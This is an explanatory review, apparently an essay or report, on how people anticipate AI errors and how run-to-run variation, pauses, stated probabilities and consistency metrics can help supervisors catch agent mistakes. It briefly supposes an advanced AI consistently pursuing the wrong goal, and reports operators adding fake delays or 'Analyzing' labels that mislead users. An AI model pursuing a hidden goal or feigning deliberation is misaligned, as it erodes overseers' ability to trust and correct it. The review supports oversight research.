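An AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern makes people less willing to use an AI tool. They showed 577 people a tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

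The more errors the tool made, the less people bid, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. Whether those errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

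Anthis and colleagues explain this with two ideas. *Alignment* is how well a tool's successes and failures match what people expect, and *clarity* is how sure people are of what the tool can do. A calculator is unlike a person, but it has both because people know what it is good for. In the experiment, both patterns of error depended on the complexity of the diagram, and the researchers think the two patterns were equally easy to notice. They expect errors with no noticeable pattern to reduce reliance more, but they haven't tested this. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little research has compared patterns of AI error.

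The average bid can't show whether people had learned where the tool fails, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. Someone who bid 10 cents on easy diagrams and 40 on hard ones would have the same average as someone who bid 25 on everything.

The bids also changed less than the evidence seems to justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI. But another experiment also found that people adjust slowly.

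*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

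Suppose a supervisor expects an agent to get 70% of bookings right, as if they had seen it get 7 out of 10 right. The agent then fails on four group bookings in a row. If the supervisor treats all bookings alike, Bayes' rule lowers the expected success rate to 7 / (10 + 4), or 50%. A supervisor who lowered their expectation by half as much would expect 60%.

People also carried their estimates from one task to the next. Those who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. A supervisor who has watched Fixed handle hundreds of single rooms perfectly may therefore expect too much of it on its first group booking.

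People do improve with practice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions with an AI's help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it and wrongly followed it on 1.7%. Their judgement improved over time. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people could learn from experience how to interpret an AI's confidence ratings.

### Whether people can use their model of other people

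The argument for humanlike variability assumes that observers can predict a machine's behaviour with the mental model they already use for people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise about AI. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

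For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, their reasoning followed regular patterns. After training on the judgements, BERT, a small language model, could predict from the text of the questions whether someone would change their estimate (AUC 0.81). It predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones.

People can generalise about an AI's abilities in regular ways and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine an AI that can only do arithmetic. People soon learn to use it only for arithmetic, so it is always right. A more capable AI can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People who see it succeed at multivariable calculus will naturally trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time.

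The researchers looked for the same effect in eight real models. They scored each one from 0 to 1 on how well its answers matched people's expectations. For users willing to rely on an answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, though the highest score was only 0.392. The human expectations in these calculations came from BERT. The result shows that a more capable model can be harder to judge, but all eight models are now old, so it doesn't show that this is true of today's models.

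Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested more directly whether people apply their model of humans to AI. They used 414 maths problems on which the success of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants predicted either a person's answers or ChatGPT's. When the share of people who got a problem wrong was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their predictions of success by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. They still relied on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's answers, about half as much as for a person.

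In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. Humans got more of the easy problems right (78% against 66%) and the AI got more of the hard ones right (66% against 23%), so the best plan was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. For some participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the rest, the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

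At the end, 34% of people with the humanlike AI chose their AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of people with the black box. Fewer people chose the best plan with the humanlike AI (55%) than with the black box (73%). The two versions were equally accurate, so the humanlike presentation alone made people worse at learning where the AI failed.

This is a problem for the argument in favour of humanlike variability. Humanlike design didn't raise trust overall in the six-country chatbot experiment, but this result suggests that it can still lead people to trust a machine with the wrong tasks, perhaps by encouraging them to predict its behaviour using a mental model that doesn't fit it. The experiment tested humanlike presentation, though, and didn't vary the AI's behaviour from one run to the next.

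Judging an AI as if it were a person can also make people too harsh. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents failed answers from a parenting chatbot. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. After seeing the more understandable kind of failure, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after the stranger kind. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, and its strange errors were weaker evidence of its ability than they would have been of a person's.

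However, people don't treat an AI entirely as they would a person. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues ran a trivia experiment with 203 people for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). Participants who got no feedback expected an AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of question. A supervisor who expects the same of Fixed will be slow to suspect that it handles single rooms perfectly but always fails at group bookings.

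Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. Past success changed people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought an AI was less able to learn from its mistakes.

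### Humanlike errors and humanlike noise

If people partly rely on their model of humans anyway, developers could try to make AI errors fit that model. Hackaday's *AI Mistakes Are Different and That's a Problem* (2025) summarises an argument by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. Human mistakes tend to cluster, to come at the edges of what someone knows, and to increase when people are tired or bored, and society has long experience of catching them. In Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, they suggest that training could penalise an AI more for mistakes that people find less intelligible. Raux similarly proposes, in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), weighting an AI's successes and failures by what people would infer from them.

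Humanlike variability could make an AI's errors easier to anticipate but harder to spot. A supervisor would immediately notice a booking for the year 1926, but might miss one for the wrong Friday because it looks like any other booking.

The part of human error that a machine copies also matters. Suppose human clerks find group bookings difficult, and two agents each handle 1,000 requests, including 200 group bookings. Both agents fail on 80 group bookings and nothing else. One agent fails on every group booking for more than ten rooms. The other has a 40% chance of failing on each group booking, whatever its size.

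Both agents make humanlike errors, and a supervisor used to human clerks would know to watch the group bookings. With the agent that fails on large groups, the supervisor could soon learn to check only those 80 bookings and catch every error. With the other agent, the supervisor would have to check all 200 group bookings to catch all 80 errors, however long they had worked with it.

Experience with people doesn't help with the remaining uncertainty, because human slips are unpredictable in the same way. A manager who has trained a hundred receptionists may know that a new one will probably get some group bookings wrong this week, but not which ones. The best anyone can do with the agent that fails at random on 40% of group bookings is to predict success every time and be right 60% of the time.

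## Variation that tells the observer something

A new recruit's behaviour might show a manager which of the recruit's bookings are wrong, which experience with human receptionists can't do. People often slow down, hedge or change their minds when a case is difficult. If Clerk did the same, its supervisor could spot individual risky bookings without first learning which kinds of request it gets wrong. Fixed gives no such clue. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, point out that a robot that performs every action in the same way may look more certain and capable than it is.

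Variation in a machine's behaviour can tell an observer something useful only if the behaviour depends on a state the observer cares about, such as how likely a booking is to be wrong. Let Y be the behaviour and S the state. Variation in Y is *informative* about S if P(S | Y) differs from P(S) for at least some values of Y, and *decorative* if it never does. Informative variation helps an observer only if their own estimate of P(S | Y) is close to the true one.

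### Two ways to pause

Suppose Clerk handles 1,000 requests, 800 easy and 200 hard. It gets 95% of the easy ones right and 70% of the hard ones, which gives its usual success rate of 90%. It also knows these odds, and it pauses in proportion to its uncertainty:

pause = 10 × (1 − probability of being right) seconds

Clerk pauses for half a second on an easy request and three seconds on a hard one, for an average of one second. Another version of Clerk has the same success rates but pauses for three seconds on a random fifth of requests and half a second on the rest. The average and spread of the pauses are identical, so both versions look equally human. The supervisor has time to check 200 bookings.

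| Clerk's pauses | Bookings the supervisor checks | Errors caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to uncertainty | The 200 slow ones | 60 |
| Random | The 200 slow ones | 20 |
| Proportional to uncertainty | 200 of the fast ones | 10 |

Using random pauses to choose which 200 bookings to check catches about 20 errors, the same as choosing them blindly. The supervisor in the last row assumes that slow answers are careful ones, so they check the fast ones and catch fewer errors than they would with no signal.

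### Hesitating robots

People can recognise hesitation in a machine quite well. Bector and colleagues showed 55 people animations of a robot arm approaching an object. In the hesitant version, the arm paused five times and drew back slowly three times. Thirty-four viewers called it hesitant and 14 called it fearful. Before they saw the list of possible answers, they most often used the word "confused". When the researchers changed one feature at a time, 36 viewers thought longer pauses looked more hesitant, and only five thought shorter ones did.

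But longer pauses also made a fearful arm look more fearful and a confident one look less confident. Timing was similarly ambiguous in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), where people who saw an arm follow the same path with different timing drew conclusions about its confidence, how natural its motion was, and the weight of the object it was carrying. A supervisor who sees a pause still has to work out which explanation applies.

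The researchers had scripted the pauses of the arm in the animations, so the pauses didn't reflect any uncertainty. Some robots hesitate for a reason. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) recounts how Moon and colleagues recorded people reaching for the same object at the same moment, and derived a pattern of acceleration from the hesitant reaches. They then had a robot arm use the pattern when it and a person reached for the same object. According to Bector and colleagues, a later version helped people and the robot settle such conflicts without words. The robot's hesitation depended on a real conflict, which the person could also see.

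An overseer needs to know about states that are harder to see. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built a robot arm that picked up puzzle pieces on spoken instructions. Its confidence that it had found the right piece was the difference between the probabilities it gave to the two most likely pieces. In one version, the arm waited 3 × (1 − confidence) seconds before acting and moved more slowly when it was less confident. In the other, it always waited 1.5 seconds and moved at full speed.

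Eleven students watched videos of both versions and rated how confident the robot seemed. Their ratings correlated with the robot's internal confidence at 0.73 when its timing depended on that confidence and at 0.40 when it didn't. The students may have picked up some of the robot's confidence even in the second case because both versions visibly changed course when the speaker corrected them.

This is the best evidence that a machine can make its uncertainty readable through timing, but it comes from a small study that varied pauses and speed together. The study also doesn't show whether the slow moves were more often wrong. The robot's vision system often confused green with blue, so it could have been confident about the wrong piece. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues came closer to addressing this in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, where some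 participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance and others learned that they didn't. Bector and colleagues cite the work as showing that such warnings can give people more appropriate expectations of a robot.

People may misread a pause that a robot copies from humans. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, used a board game in which players want their opponent to capture some of their pieces but not others. They asked eight people to move a piece as if they wanted to lose it, and many stopped for longer before lifting it. A robot arm then made the same move with a stop of either 2 seconds or 0.2 seconds. Ten people who watched in person rated the arm as more intelligent with the longer stop, apparently taking the pause for thinking rather than an invitation to capture the piece.

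On video, the same ten people's ratings of perceived intelligence did not differ significantly. The in-person finding may also be due to chance. The researchers tried six changes in timing and collected seven ratings of each, both in person and on video. If they tested every combination, they made 84 comparisons. About four of those would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance, and the researchers report three significant results.

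### Delays that look like thought

Chatbot designers sometimes add delays on purpose. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues based each delay on the complexity of the user's message and the chatbot's reply. Users found this chatbot more human and more satisfying than one without such delays. But a supervisor can already see how complex a message is, so the delay would add information only if it also reflected how likely the reply was to be wrong.

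In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested delays that didn't reflect any extra processing by the model. They had 240 people use the same model, GPT-4o, for writing or advice, and held back the start of every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated its answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

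The fake pauses misled people about where the answers came from, but ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between the delays. Each participant had the same delay throughout. A supervisor who sees Clerk reply quickly to one guest and slowly to the next can compare the delays, and might read more into the difference.

It is also unclear how the supervisor would interpret a slow response. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants, who judged slow predictions to be less accurate than fast ones when they came from algorithms, but more accurate when they came from humans. People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they linked effort to quality differently.

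This complicates the argument for humanlike variation, because a humanlike manner could lead people to misread the signal it is supposed to provide. If Clerk pauses in proportion to its uncertainty, its slow replies are the ones to check. People who think of Clerk as an algorithm would tend to read the pause correctly, while people who think of it as a person might draw the opposite conclusion, like the supervisor in the last row of the table. Nobody in these studies was supervising an agent, so this is a prediction, not a finding.

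*Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) found that response times affected people differently depending on whether they had used a chatbot before. *Explaining the Wait* suggests that studies of chatbot delays have been inconclusive because nothing tells users how to interpret the delay. A label could explain it, but the label may not be informative. In a study that Tan and colleagues describe, displaying "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust, but an operator could display those words whether or not any extra analysis was going on.

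### Disagreement between runs

Variation between runs can be informative even when no single run shows it. If an operator gives Clerk the same request ten times and gets four different bookings, at least some of them must be wrong. The useful measure is how much the agent's behaviour varies on that particular request.

Mehta (2026) tested this in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, using agents that searched a set of documents to answer questions. Each question required facts from more than one document. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. When a model took one or two different sequences of steps across its ten runs on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it took four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

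Mehta used AUROC (also called AUC) to measure how well disagreement detects failure. Here, this is the probability that a question the agent got wrong shows more disagreement than one it got right. The four models scored between 0.62 and 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the signal is useful but far from reliable.

An operator can act on the signal through *selective answering*, which means letting the agent answer only when it seems sure and passing the other cases to a person. Here the agent ran three times and answered only if all three runs agreed:

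| Model | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three runs agreed | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

At GPT-5's rates, an agent that ran each of 1,000 requests once would make 204 errors. Selective answering would send 448 requests to a person, including about 138 of those errors. Sending 448 at random would include about 91. Selective answering barely helped Gemini, perhaps because its best warning sign was the number of different sequences of steps it took, which a filter on final answers doesn't measure.

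Agreement between runs can't reveal errors that an agent makes every time. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, agents reached a wrong answer by the same one or two routes. Fixed's failures on group bookings are the extreme case. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by only two percentage points at most.

Disagreement and error are linked partly because hard questions cause both. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained strong for Gemini and weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. This matters more to someone trying to explain the errors than to a supervisor, who often can't tell in advance which requests are hard for the agent.

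The bigger problem is that supervisors normally see only one run, so they can't see when runs disagree, and the one answer they see may look confident. Seeing one run per question can also mislead an auditor. When Mehta ranked the four models using one randomly chosen run of each question, 29.3% of the time the order differed from the ranking based on all the runs.

Someone therefore has to pay for the extra runs and keep them from affecting each other. If Clerk books the last double room in its first run, none will be left for the second, which will then give a different answer for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. To prevent this, the hotel would have to do the extra runs on a frozen copy of its database.

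When an agent takes unusually long because it is taking extra steps, a supervisor may be able to tell from the delay that it is uncertain, even though nobody designed the delay. Mehta found that questions that took a model more steps on average also tended to produce more varied sequences of steps, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74. These correlations are based on averages over many runs, so the length of one run is probably a weaker clue.

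Removing the variation would remove the signal. In a smaller trial with 20 questions, Claude and Gemini took the same sequence of steps every time at temperature zero, and they were no more accurate than at the usual setting. The variation doesn't have to look human, and guests don't have to see it. The hotel could let the hidden copies vary, compare their answers, and send the guest one reply in Fixed's unvarying manner.

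### Explanations and stated probabilities

A written explanation can be more specific than a pause. Clerk might write, "I moved the booking because the guest suggested another date." The supervisor would then expect Clerk to do the same for the next guest who suggests one. If Clerk cancels that guest's booking instead, the explanation will have misled the supervisor.

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation lets people infer what a model will do with other inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour, even though both answers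 are correct.

The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarise news stories and answer patients' questions, and to explain each response. They broke the explanations into separate points and generated new inputs to which the same explanations should apply. Human annotators then checked how many of the expected points appeared in the model's new responses. The share was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. When the researchers included the original explanation in the prompt, the new responses followed it completely.

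The result for news may make the explanations look more informative than they are, because the score doesn't subtract what people could have predicted without them. For example, an explanation that a model includes the key event in its summaries is easy to confirm, but most readers would have expected that anyway. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Newer models do better when they state a probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether models act on the beliefs they state. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked a model 16 separate questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide, such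 as whether to test the patient.

They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. It represents how strongly the model believes that, say, the patient has the disease. The probability of a "yes" to decision j is

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The constants αⱼ and βⱼ set how much belief the decision requires and how sharply the model switches from no to yes. If the model's answers were incoherent, no single number could predict them all. For the most capable models, predictions of answers the researchers had held back ranked 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability recovered more than 90% of the improvement over guessing.

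Weaker models were less coherent, and their decisions also depended on how the researchers described the stakes. If only the average result matters, acting when the probability is at least one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the choice was framed as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

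Mehta's results seem to conflict with this. Three of the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run, and these ratings detected failures with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement between runs on the same questions. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also tested different things. A stated probability can predict what a model will decide without predicting whether the decision is right. If Clerk gives a 90% probability that a guest wants to cancel, the supervisor can expect a cancellation but still needs other evidence that the guest asked for one.

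A stated probability also depends partly on the run that produced it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities usually predicted decisions better when both came from the same piece of reasoning. A supervisor who wants to know what Clerk will do for a particular guest should therefore ask in that guest's chat, because a fresh copy of Clerk may reason differently and reach a different answer.

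## How much AI agents vary from run to run

To find out how often a fresh copy of Clerk would act differently, someone has to give it the same request many times and compare what it does. Researchers have done this with real agents, including some that handle airline bookings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) develops a detailed set of measures for it. The paper takes its idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how often a system works, and also whether it behaves the same way twice, copes with disturbances, fails in foreseeable ways and does limited damage when it fails.

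### Scoring consistency

Their score for *outcome consistency* starts with p, the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task. The variance between runs is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always completes the task scores 1, and so does one that always fails it. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The overall score is the average across tasks. Two agents with the same success rate can score very differently:

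| | Always fails the same fifth of tasks | Has an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks completed five times in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

A test that counts only the best of five attempts favours erratic agents, but a hotel can't charge a guest's card five times and keep the best attempt.

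Testing an erratic agent only five times per task also makes it look steadier than it is. The agent in the right-hand column will, by luck, succeed in all five runs on a third of its tasks, and each of those tasks gets a perfect score of 1. Its measured score will average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

*Path consistency* has two scores. One compares how often the agent uses each type of action, and the other compares the order. Suppose Clerk handles a request by checking availability, asking about the room and taking payment. When it gets the same request again, it asks about the room before it checks availability. It used each action the same number of times in both runs, so it scores 1 for frequency. The order score is based on the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other (here two). Dividing that number by the length of the longer sequence (three)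 and subtracting the result from 1 gives Clerk an order score of 0.33.

*Resource consistency* measures how similar runs are in their use of resources such as time and money. The score is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. If one run costs 1 cent and another costs 3 cents, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. With several resources, the formula uses their average CV.

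Rabanser and colleagues also measure "predictability", by which they mean how well an agent's confidence matches its success. Roboticists use the word differently. Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent to rate its confidence after a task, then check the ratings for *calibration* and *discrimination*. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it gives its successes higher ratings than its failures.

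If Clerk gets 90% of bookings right and always states 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the supervisor choose which bookings to check. A combined measure takes the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and subtracts it from 1. Clerk would score 0.91. If it stated 95% confidence in its correct bookings and 30% in its wrong ones, it would score 0.99. An agent could score well on this measure and still take steps that surprise the people watching it.

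### Fifteen models, five runs each

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after others found errors in the remaining 24.

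Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the models where they could, so the variation in those models came from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, ran at their default settings because the researchers couldn't do this for them.

Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though some of the newer models were much more accurate. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and tiny on GAIA. Outcome consistency was modest at best in every model, and agents that could complete a task often failed it on some runs.

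Agents were more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from the researchers' university, Princeton, gives the model 0.857 for consistency in how often it took each action and 0.754 for consistency in their order. The order can matter more to an auditor. If a hotel promises to check a guest's identity before changing a booking, an agent that always checks but sometimes does so afterwards breaks that promise.

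The amount of computing an agent used varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Most agents handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A supervisor would see this as variation too, because people word the same request differently.

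Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more in how they do it. But part of the explanation may be that weak agents fail the same tasks every time. According to Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the most consistent agent on that benchmark solved only 34.7% of the tasks. It scored 0.72 for overall consistency, compared with 0.67 for an agent that solved 71.5%.

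The lowest possible outcome score is higher for weak agents than for agents that solve half their tasks. An agent that solves 20% of tasks can't score below 0.36, however erratic it is, because the average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. An agent that solves half its tasks can score 0.

Other results don't fit the pattern. The most consistent agent in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* completed 83.1% of the airline tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites another paper by Mehta, which found that consistency tends to rise with accuracy across models. It is therefore still unclear whether making a model more capable makes it more or less consistent.

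### When variety is wanted

Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be a poor tool. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit, but it may adapt less well to unexpected obstacles than one that tries different routes. Training an agent to be consistent might also stop it from exploring and finding better strategies. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users who value variety leave path consistency out of the overall score.

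The argument about obstacles only supports responding to circumstances, not choosing at random. Fixed could also respond to circumstances if its developer gave it rules for them, such as what to do when a room database stops responding. Random choice has a clearer advantage when nobody knows which route is best, because an agent that tries several over many runs can find out. A hotel could run those trials on a copy of its system before any guest used the agent.

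Variation in outcomes can still be a problem. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the same request on two, which could expose the airline to legal claims.

They also say that consistency matters less when a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. A programmer can ignore an odd suggestion from a coding assistant, but a customer-service agent's reply goes straight to the customer. This assumes the reviewer notices odd suggestions, and reviewers who overtrust the assistant are less likely to.

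### Results from newer models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent in a test of agents that operate a computer. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of each of 50 tasks, with the model set to low reasoning effort. The model got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the other six tasks in none. If full credit counts as success, its outcome consistency is 0.97.

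Astra's success rate was 87.2%, and it completed 84% of tasks five times in a row. If it had had an 87.2% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about half of them. Astra's outcomes were much more like Fixed's than Clerk's. The same model's outcome consistency was 0.94 with a faster method of input and output.

Other recent agents were less consistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on agents that repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. Results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent agent, GPT-Sol, and on 46% for the least consistent, Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time. About 22% of the variance in its scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest from differences between tasks.

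Even the amount of variation was hard to measure. Sonnet's results varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks, but in a separate set of runs on 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46%. If the 50 had been chosen at random, about 13 would have been expected to vary, but 23 did. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point improvement in an agent's success rate takes about nine runs of a large coding benchmark.

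Astra's high score doesn't prove that newer models in general have become consistent. The test used only 50 tasks, and on nearly all of them Astra either succeeded every time or failed every time. A harder set might have included more tasks that Astra could complete only some of the time.

### The same tools with different details

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured which tools agents called separately from what details they supplied, because an agent can call the right tool but give it the wrong date. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The tools were simulations that always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

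Agents called tools in a fairly stable order, with an average score of 0.87 on the same measure of order that Rabanser and colleagues use. The details they supplied to the tools, called arguments, were less stable, at 0.69. Their final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time, even when they called the same tools in the same order.

Task length may explain why this result differs from the finding that agents' order of actions is unstable. Even Yagubyan's hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, which can be reordered in only a few ways. Long sequences give an agent many more chances to diverge.

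When an instruction was ambiguous, the score for arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear instructions, and the score for order was 0.79, compared with 0.89. A supervisor could therefore expect more variation from Clerk when a guest's message can mean two things. Some of that variation might be reasonable, because Clerk's reading of the message could differ between runs and still be sensible each time.

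Agents also failed more often in cases where their sequence of tools varied more. They were correct 90.2% of the time in the half of cases with the steadier sequences and 61.2% in the other half. Variation in the tools' arguments was not significantly linked to correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign.

That conclusion may be too reassuring. His test counted a run as correct only if the agent called all the necessary tools, so skipping one both changed the sequence and made the run fail. The argument score also counts every difference equally, although searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" may not matter and changing the date in a booking does. A hotel would need to compare the details that affect the booking separately from the rest.

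Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two tool calls, because 60% of differences between runs began there. But the tasks were so short that there were few later steps where differences could begin. The hotel would also need a reference run to compare each chat with, and there may not be one for a guest's unusual request.

### Separating systematic errors from scattered ones

Consistency scores treat reliable success and reliable failure alike. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at errors and asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way. They split error into two parts:

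error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and *variance* is how much its attempts differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, from 0 if all of the error comes from bias to 1 if all of it comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues ask how advanced AI is likely to go wrong. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, while one whose failures had no common direction would have high variance. They compare high-variance failures to industrial accidents, and think these failures could still cause serious harm but would need different remedies.

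Researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, which also tended to be harder. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. They found a similar result on coding tasks when they compared attempts with more actions to attempts with fewer.

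Unlike letting models ramble, asking them to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced it, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. But an agent that has already cancelled a booking can't average that action with another attempt.

Error-incoherence fell with size in Qwen3 models on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that rise was noisy. It also rose with size in small models that the researchers trained to imitate a mathematical procedure step by step.

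Each multiple-choice attempt had different worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance in the results may be due to those examples rather than run-to-run variation.

### Objections to the "hot mess" result

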